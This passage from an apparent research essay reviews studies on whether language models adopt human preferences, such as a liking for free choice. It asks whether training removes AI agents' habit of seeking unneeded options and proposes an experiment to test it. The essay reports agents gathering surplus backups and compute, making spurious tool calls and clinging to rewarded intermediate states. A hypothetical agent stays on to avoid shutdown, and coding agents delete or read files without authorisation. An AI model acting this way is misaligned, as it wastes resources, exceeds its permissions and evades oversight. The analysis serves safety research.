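When the safe amount was 10 coins, following the human preference cost nothing, and the model followed it in 37.5% of sessions, taking the safe amount when it came in the currency people liked but not when it came in the other. When the safe amount was 5 coins, following the preference cost half the expected value, and the share fell to 17.0%. In those sessions, the model still copied the human preference even though the currency people liked was worth no more than the other.

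The models could have assumed that people had some unknown reason for their preference. To rule this out, Yechiam and Tarabeih reran the study with reports that gave no evidence of a preference. For example, one report was that people took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models copied the "preference" about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a liking for Tenits in every written reply.

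The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured it with λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally. The models read about an invented experiment. In the first version, people avoided coin tosses that could lose them money, and in the second, they accepted them. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.94 after the second. The number of participants in the invented experiment, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

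In the last study, the models read the abstracts of real papers that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human average of 1.96, and 1.04 after one that reported almost no loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling. If so, the literature on the free-choice premium could help produce that premium in models that read it.

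These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than they seem, because the human preference was in the prompt. The experiments show how models respond to a report they are given, not what they learned from pretraining. In the study with real papers, the prompt also included an instruction to use only the information provided, which is close to asking the models to copy it. The currency study is better evidence because its questions were about the models' own preferences. It shows that a model can take on a human preference without being rewarded for it, and keep some of that preference even when the price is high.

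### What post-training does to human-like behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models before and after post-training. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the participant made.

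In almost every direct comparison, post-trained models predicted people worse than the base models they came from. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, which would make them fit noisy human behaviour worse. Binz and colleagues found that this can't fully explain the gap, because the models also got worse at guessing each person's most likely response.

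Three of the tasks in Psych-201 are related to the value of choice:

- one from Chambon and colleagues' work on learning from free and forced choices;
- a creative video game in which empowerment helps to explain how people explore;
- a slot-machine task from a study of how sensitivity to the instrumental value of choice grows with age.

None of the three tasks seems to measure a preference for choices that bring no further benefit. Chambon and colleagues studied how people learned from the two kinds of trial, not which kind they preferred, and the choices in the slot-machine study were useful. Binz and colleagues report their results by broad domain, averaging these three tasks with dozens of others on learning from reward.

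We can't tell from a small drop in overall fit whether post-training removed any particular bias. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts, which would explain why the drop is among the largest on reasoning tasks. But when a free and a forced option give the same reward, neither is a wrong answer, so this kind of training would probably do little to change which one a model takes. A copied premium on free choice might therefore fade only where it lowers the reward, much as the copying did in the currency experiment.

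Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. On tasks it had never seen, Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier set of these experiments, predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before fine-tuning.

### Whether a stated preference changes behaviour

A chatbot asked whether it would rather choose for itself may just repeat what people tend to say. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences motivate them. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were coherent and included some preferences that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

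The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a contest in which good work would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language models judged each pair of texts, and Zhou and Ackerman counted only unanimous verdicts. No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when it preferred the outcome, and a larger gap between the two outcomes made no difference.

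The models could have written better. Telling them to try their hardest improved all four kinds of text, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant abstracts. When Zhou and Ackerman replaced the prize with something harmful, such as funding for a bioweapon, the texts got worse overall. The models were therefore responding to the prize, which counts against the objection that they may not have believed in it.

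This is good evidence against treating a model's stated preferences as drives. It is weaker evidence about option-seeking, because an agent can consistently choose something without working harder for it. A person may order vanilla over chocolate every time but be unwilling to run for it. An agent that always took the route with more options when doing so took no extra effort could still gain a lot of access over a long task.

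Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a closer link between models' reports and their behaviour. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they had to choose one of two tasks to carry out. They tended to pick the one they had rated higher, and when they did, its rating was 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work, at 0.33 to 0.41.

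The two results are less opposed than they seem. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, and a model may rate the tasks it can do well more highly. Counting to a billion, which no chatbot would do well, got a low rating. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the prize. When Nahum and colleagues changed only the framing, their results were closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising money or encouraging the model raised the ratings but improved the work only in some models. Telling a model that its effort was pointless reliably made the work worse.

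Nahum and colleagues also found a sign of imitation. They asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with people's ratings for both humans (0.47) and AI systems (0.39). For example, the models gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which participants expected to motivate people but not AI. Models that report human tastes as their own could also report a human taste for choosing.

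### Models that chose their own tasks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models then started on the version they had chosen, so the choice had a consequence. Some tasks were dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was dull, even after allowing for how much text it took, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

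The models also chose which questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, and nearly all of them preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which mostly invited reflection on abstract subjects. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the most popular over the least popular 97% of the time.

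Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since a developer would want a model that doesn't mind dull work. Human writing is an obvious possible source of the dislike of tedium, because people constantly complain about it. But Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't test where any of the preferences came from. The leisure result also has a simpler possible explanation. Wang and colleagues built those questions by working backwards from what models wrote when free to write anything, so the models may have picked the questions they found easiest to answer. The questions were also machine-written, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

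None of this shows whether models like having a choice. Wang and colleagues call their method "forced choice" because the model had to pick one of two tasks, but by the definition used in studies of pigeons and people, every trial was a free choice.

The models also had "free time" on a computer with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These activities are very different from gathering resources, although the ten-turn limit left little opportunity for that.

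A questionnaire is unlikely to settle whether a language model values autonomy. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave Claude models a wellbeing scale that includes autonomy, and the answers changed when they reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. In another experiment, they let the models move freely between four rooms, each containing letters on a different subject. The models' choices of room often matched their stated preferences, though more closely in some models than in others. This evidence suggests that a model's actions are a better guide to its motivations than its score for autonomy.

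### Models that could set their own bets

Three studies come closer to autonomy, including Lehr and colleagues' essay experiment. In *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic human need. They put four GPT and Llama models on a simulated question-and-answer platform under three conditions. The models' choices depended partly on a built-in attention bias and partly on social influence, which led them to conform to others and made popular things more popular. These results concern what influences a model's choices and don't show whether a model wants to choose for itself.

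Lehr and colleagues varied the freedom to choose, but only to a limited extent. Their free-choice instruction also said that the researchers already had plenty of one kind of essay and that the other would be more useful, which is standard in research on people. They measured how much the essay changed GPT-4o's opinion, not whether GPT-4o preferred having the choice.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a slot machine, starting each game with $100. The machine won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each bet lost 10% on average and the best decision was to stop immediately. Every bet was $10 in one condition, while in the other the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. No model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games with fixed bets, but when models chose how much to bet, they went bankrupt in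 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

A model that can place larger bets can also lose its money faster. To control for this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet any amount up to it. The group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points. It often made smaller bets, but it kept betting for longer.

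They then worked out which part of the freedom mattered, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who sets the bet | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The program, at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Letting the models choose a stake once had little effect, but letting them choose again after a loss had a large one. Part of the difference may be mechanical, because a player who loses $70 has only $30 left, too little for another bet of the same size. But another comparison between fixed and revisable bets suggests that being able to change the stake also affected whether the models played at all. With a fixed stake, Llama bet in 56 games and Gemma 2 in 21, out of what appear to be 100 games each. The models may have found a losing game more attractive when they could adjust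 the stake. It may also have looked safer, since they could bet $5 instead of a larger fixed amount.

In another task, asking models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Models also raised the target partway through about half of these games, compared with 11% to 17% of games without the instruction.

This study shows that a model with more choices can do worse than one with fewer. It isn't evidence that models crave freedom, because the experimenters decided which models could set their bets, and no model could trade money for that right. The result matters for any test of option-seeking, because a model that can't use a choice well may be showing good judgment when it turns the choice down, as the pigeons did when they avoided a tempting key.

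Lee and colleagues also found little sign of imitation within the game. Showing the models an example of a player who kept raising the stakes increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. Models may copy a preference more readily when told that people hold it than when shown an example, or they may respond more strongly to a prize than to a game.

### A test of free against forced choice

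Munuera and colleagues let people choose between picking an option themselves and having one imposed on them. No published study seems to have offered a language model from 2025 or 2026 the same choice, though the task would be easy to adapt.

Suppose a model has to download a file. One button, labelled "Kestrel", opens a page with two servers, one of which works 75% of the time and the other 25%. A second button, "Delta", leads to a single server that also works 75% of the time. The model learns the odds from a list of earlier attempts or from a plain statement. It gets only one attempt and knows that the odds won't change. Otherwise, a second server would be a sensible backup, and choosing Kestrel would not show an intrinsic preference for having options. Both routes should also take the same number of steps, since models may avoid extra work.

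The experimenters would then raise the success rate of the single server to 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. At some point, a model that likes to choose should become indifferent. A simple way to find that point is to fit

log odds of the free route = b × (best − forced) + c

"Best" is the success rate of the better free server, "forced" is that of the imposed one, b is how strongly the model responds to the odds, and c is its preference for the free route when the payoffs are equal. The premium, c/b, is the extra success rate needed to cancel that preference. Fitting the three rates from Munuera and colleagues' second experiment (68%, 49% and 39%) gives b ≈ 6.0 and c ≈ 0.69. The premium is therefore about 0.11, and people should be indifferent at about 0.86, close to Munuera and colleagues' estimate of 0.88.

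This kind of fit works on language models, at least large ones. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used a related method to estimate how much models acting as travel assistants would pay for particular features. The estimates for the larger models were meaningful, although some differed systematically from what people pay.

Several problems could spoil the test:

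- **Position and labels.** In the slot-machine study *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, Wang and colleagues found that models almost always began with the option called X, though X and Y paid the same. Each route should appear first half the time, and the names should swap between runs.
- **Recall of the literature.** A model that recognises the experiment might give the answer it has read about. The prompt should avoid words such as "free choice" and "slot machine", and the experimenters should use several unrelated cover stories. Afterwards they could ask the model which study the task resembles, and analyse the runs where it names the right one separately.
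- **Variety.** A page with two servers has more on it. In a control version, the forced route would also show two servers, and the program would pick one at random.
- **Who decides.** People paid about half as much to avoid a coin toss as to avoid another person's decision. The imposed server should sometimes come from a random draw and sometimes from a user or another AI agent.
- **Small samples.** If a model takes the free route 55% of the time, about 400 independent runs are needed before the result stands two standard errors above chance. Runs of one model on one prompt are hardly independent, so the cover stories matter more than the number of runs.

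Another condition could test whether the model was imitating people. Before the task, half of the prompts would include a statement that people usually take the two-server route, and the other half would include a statement that people usually avoid it. If the model's preference followed the statement, as the preference for Tenits did, it would be hard to call that preference the model's own.

Running the test on the same model before and after post-training would help to trace where a preference came from.

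| Base model | After post-training | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the free route more often | Same or weaker lean | Human writing |
| Takes the free route more often | Stronger lean | Human writing, strengthened by post-training |
| No lean | Takes the free route more often | Post-training |

The second and third rows would support reward-based arguments such as Turner's. They wouldn't show which part of post-training was responsible, so experimenters would need versions of the model from several stages of training. That limits the test to open models, and developers don't always release the base versions. Binz and colleagues could not get base versions of the larger models in the latest Qwen generations.

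A base model also needs a different kind of prompt, because it continues text instead of following instructions. The experimenters could give it a log of an unnamed player's downloads and have it fill in the next button. Its answer would be a prediction about that player, and might rest on the assumption that the player is human. The experimenters should give the post-trained version the same log as well as the ordinary instructions, so that they don't mistake an effect of the prompt for a difference in preference.

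A model that showed no preference for either route might not have understood the odds. The test should therefore include trials in which one route is clearly better, such as a single server that always works versus two that usually fail. If the model doesn't pick the better route in those trials, its indifference elsewhere isn't evidence about whether it likes to choose.

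## What unneeded options cost, and whether training removes the habit

A language model that tends to choose the route with more options might lose that tendency in later training, because unneeded options take time and money that could have gone to the task. If the score reflects this, training should favour agents that don't seek them. This objection applies to every way in which an AI system could come to seek options, and some evidence supports it. The language models that copied a human preference for one invented currency copied it less when doing so was expensive.

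The objection is right that training pushes against the habit, but how hard it pushes depends mainly on how much the habit wastes and whether the score includes that waste.

### A backup that one task in ten needs

Suppose a task pays 1, and each step of delay multiplies the payoff by 0.99. Before starting, an agent can spend five steps securing a backup, such as a second machine. In 10% of tasks something breaks, and an agent without a backup fails. In the other 90% the backup is useless. The average payoffs are:

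- never securing it: 0.9 × 1 = 0.900
- always securing it: 0.99⁵ = 0.951
- securing it only when needed: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.951 = 0.995

An agent that starts without backups gains 0.051 by always securing one, so training rewards this habit. It can gain another 0.044 by learning to secure backups selectively. If it could tell the tasks apart and training went on long enough, it would learn to do so, as the objection predicts.

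On average the two gains are about the same size, but within a single task they differ greatly. Having a backup raises the payoff from 0 to 0.951 in a task that needs it, while skipping the backup raises the payoff only from 0.951 to 1 in a task that doesn't. An agent that wrongly skips a backup loses about 19 times what it gains by rightly skipping one, so skipping raises its expected payoff only if it is more than 95% sure that nothing will break.

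A crude rule for when to secure a backup can also do worse than always securing one. If an agent secured a backup only in tasks it recognised as risky, and never mistook a safe task for a risky one, it would have to recognise more than 54% of the risky tasks to beat an agent that always secured one.

The share of tasks that need the backup matters a lot.

| Tasks that need the backup | Never secure it | Always secure it | Secure it only when needed |
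|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| 4.9% | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.951 | 0.985 |

Getting a backup on every task lowers average reward when fewer than about 4.9% of tasks need it. Training should then remove the habit, even if the agent can't tell which tasks need the backup. Above that threshold, the agent gains less from becoming selective as more tasks need the backup. The gain falls from 0.044 when 10% of tasks need it to 0.034 when 30% do.

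The less effort an option takes to acquire, the less often it has to be useful to be worth having. A backup that takes one step is worth making if one task in a hundred needs it. The spare compute in Turner's examples also takes little effort to acquire, so it could be worth having on average even if it is useless in nearly every task.

### When the reward function pays for the means

In the backup example, the reward function is correct and the habit is an inefficient way to earn the reward, so more training would push against it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a case in which the reward function is slightly wrong and more training makes things worse.

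Their environment has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave for the instrumental goal succeeds with only a small probability, ε. At the instrumental goal, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward, M, and then sends the agent back to the common state.

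With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the developers' reward function gives the agent 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal, to reward progress. The agent then earns 5 per step by staying there, but only 105/102, or about 1.03, per step by making round trips. It therefore stays forever and gets the lowest true reward possible. Any reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect, even though the terminal goal gives 100.

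Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula. Up to a change of scale, the faulty reward function is

(1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward for being in a state, V is the value of the state (which includes the reward that should follow it), and β is the degree to which the function confuses the two. They prove that for any β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 2% is sufficient.

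They identify two features that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can rarely visit high-reward states, and it can often visit states that have high value but earn far less reward than average. Without these features, a little confusion does little harm. If half of all attempts to leave the common state succeeded, a round trip would take about four steps, and β would have to reach about 58% before the agent stopped making the trip.

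We can add the same mistake to the backup example by giving the agent a small bonus for each step it spends gathering backups. Each step of delay reduces the payoff by 1%, so with any bonus above 0.01 the agent does better by gathering for one more step than by finishing. It never finishes if there is always more to gather, but it loses only five steps if there is just one backup. The mistake is therefore a greater risk in an agent that can always get more money or computing power than in one that can get only a single spare key.

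A developer might make this mistake without noticing, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent will tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A common way of training reward models treats that preference as a judgment about the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips cover only one step, the learned reward function equals the value function apart from a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

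They point to a 2018 study in which Atari agents trained on learned reward functions. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function gave it reward for being close to success. They also describe a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the reward function gives reward for steps towards shutdown, the agent can get more by staying on and repeating those steps.

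The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict to hold exactly in real systems. Developers can use a method from 1999 that rewards an agent for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, it penalizes moving away from the goal as much as it rewards moving closer, so hovering brings no net reward. An agent that never finishes its task is easy to notice, but a reward model that slightly over-rewards spare resources, so that every task takes five steps too many, would be much harder to spot.

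### Efficiency penalties

The 0.99 in the backup example depends on the score reflecting delay. If developers score only the final answer, a useless backup doesn't lower the agent's score.

Some training works this way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which it usually needed a search tool to answer, and 500 maths problems, which it could solve without one. They rewarded only correct answers. In one version, every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like the label of a web index. On maths problems from a separate test set, the trained model searched 40.1% of the time when the tag was added and 0.9% of the time when it wasn't. Its accuracy was similar (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so scoring only the answers would hardly have revealed the unnecessary searches.

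Yang and colleagues then subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%. A direct penalty can therefore almost eliminate this kind of habit, at least if the judging model can recognise an unnecessary call.

Commercial developers use such penalties too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reward falls as it uses more text, tool calls and turns. The penalty for an amount of effort x is

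C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy tasks and take its time on hard ones, so each extra step costs less the longer the task already is. With made-up values of k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, five surplus tool calls add 3.8 to the penalty in a task that otherwise takes five calls, but only 0.9 in a task that takes 300. Surplus resources are therefore cheapest in long tasks, where an agent has the most opportunity to gather them.

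Other penalties do not apply to small excesses. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes one that starts only when a turn exceeds 400 tokens, so a one-line command that reserves a second machine does not trigger it. *ToolVision* (2026) penalises tool calls only above a set number. Both rules are reasonable ways to avoid discouraging useful work, but a mild habit of seeking unneeded options could persist under them.

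### Credit for long sequences of actions

Even if the score reflects the waste, the training algorithm has to link the lower score to the action that caused it. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during an attempt, which can include several rounds of summarising its own work and continuing. A useless backup is therefore rewarded along with everything else when the attempt succeeds, as Turner's argument assumes.

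Comparing many attempts can correct this, but small losses take many comparisons to detect. Suppose the agent in the backup example also fails 40% of tasks for unrelated reasons. In a task that needs the backup, the average payoff is 0.57 with it and 0 without it, so a few attempts are enough to show its worth. In the other tasks, the average is 0.57 with it and 0.60 without it. It would take about 2,100 attempts with the backup and as many without it for that difference to reach two standard errors. Large developers can run that many attempts for a habit that appears in every task, but probably not for one that takes a different form in each.

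The training algorithm can also change how strong the pressure is. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Cursor removed the division because it greatly exaggerates small differences when every attempt is correct.

In the backup example, that exaggeration would be strong enough to reverse what the agent learns. Suppose half the attempts in each group secure a backup, and nothing else goes wrong. In a task that doesn't need a backup, scores lie only 0.0245 from their average, but the division raises that distance to 1, the same as in a task where the backup decides success. An agent that couldn't tell the tasks apart would get nine equally strong lessons against backups for each one in favour. It would stop securing them, although that lowers its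 average payoff from 0.951 to 0.900. Without the division, each lesson in favour is about 19 times as strong as each lesson against, so the agent would learn to secure a backup every time.

### Learning that a tool wasn't needed

An agent can't learn to do without something if it never tries. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with tools available rarely attempt a task without them, so training provides little evidence about whether the tools were necessary. They argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls is a poor solution because it also discourages useful calls on hard questions.

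They forced at least two of every 16 attempts at a question to go without tools, and made the penalty grow with the number of the 16 that succeeded. Suppose a correct attempt made enough surplus tool calls to lose half its reward under the full penalty. That attempt would keep 56% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, and 94% if only two were.

Compared with GRPO, this cut tool calls by an average of 18% to 25%, depending on the model, and improved accuracy. But for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, most of the reduction came from questions that required looking things up. On maths problems it made 0.99 calls per question after the new training and 0.96 after GRPO. On a set of school-level maths problems, the original model answered 90.2% correctly without tools. After the new training it answered 92.0% correctly and still made about one call per problem. The model seems to have kept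 a habit of checking once with a tool despite training meant to limit tool use, perhaps because one call added so little to the penalty.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may also learn the wrong signal for when it needs a tool. Their model learned to search when it saw the tag, even though the tag was unrelated to whether searching would help. This happened with the search tool, which the model had learned to use well, but not with a code tool that it never learned to use effectively. More capable agents might therefore be more prone to this waste, although an experiment with 1,000 training questions is weak evidence for that.

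### Surplus actions by finished agents

Deployed coding agents still do more than their users ask for, whatever efficiency penalties their developers used. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four products in about 7,500 runs across 500 harmless scenarios. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something or read sensitive files without the user's authorisation. In one scenario, the user asked for a tidy-up, and several agents deleted the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish.

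In the scenarios Qu and colleagues first compared, Claude Code was never overeager when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, but it was overeager in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement. The software around the model affected how often agents were overeager more than the model itself did. Three products that let the agent act freely had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while one that stops to ask the user had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%.

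*SNARE* (2026) used a similar approach and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. It designed its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. *SNARE* also notes that task-completion benchmarks count a run as a success even if the agent took unauthorised actions along the way. Developers who select models by these benchmarks therefore do nothing to discourage unneeded actions.

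Little of this is evidence of option-seeking. Deleting the only copy of a password file, for example, leaves everyone with fewer options. One of Qu and colleagues' scenario types does involve hoarding credentials, but the overall rates combine it with many others. The results do show that agents can keep habits that gain them nothing even after extensive training, and that a clear limit in the prompt can suppress such habits, which one would not expect from a strong drive.

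### What animals and people pay

Selection is good at removing traits that reduce the number of offspring. In a simple model of a large population, a variant that leaves 1% fewer offspring falls from 99% of the population to 1% in about 900 generations. People and animals still prefer free choices after a very long period of selection. A preference that has lasted much longer than 900 generations must have done very little harm in the wild or had benefits that made up for the harm. Laboratory tests remove its usual benefits on purpose, so they overstate how much it harmed the animals' ancestors.

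Another animal habit that looks wasteful follows the same pattern. Many species work for food when identical food is freely available nearby. This is called *contrafreeloading*, and it has been found in rats, pigeons, pigs and macaques. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* describes captive grizzly bears that spent more time opening food boxes than eating the free food. Working for food may help an animal learn where else it could eat. According to the review *Food Grinding Behavior*, animals deprived of food contrafreeload less, so they seem to cut back when the waste matters more.

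Some preferences lead animals to give up much more reward. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* reports that birds that preferred an option with signals about the coming reward earned an average of 51 rewards over five sessions, compared with about 92 when there were no signals. The birds preferred signals, not choice, but the result shows that an animal shaped by selection can give up nearly half its reward in a situation its ancestors never met. A trained AI system might do the same in a situation its training didn't cover.

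The human preference for choosing is smaller, and it weakens when choosing means giving up more reward. But it did not fade during the experiment by Munuera and colleagues. When the forced option gave more reward, people kept taking the free choice at a steady rate throughout each block, though the rewards were only symbols.

In the backup example, a preference as strong as the human one, worth 17% of the payoff, would outweigh about 15 steps of delay, three times what the backup takes. An AI agent that started with such a preference would therefore keep securing useless backups until training changed the preference. Training can do that, since it adjusts the agent after every batch of attempts, and developers can make the penalty as large as they like. Yang and colleagues' penalty for an unnecessary call was half the value of a correct answer, about three times the strength of the human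 preference. It worked because it was easy to judge that a maths problem didn't need a web search. It is harder to judge whether an agent needed its tenth machine, and a judge that couldn't determine this would have to allow the machine or risk penalising prudence.
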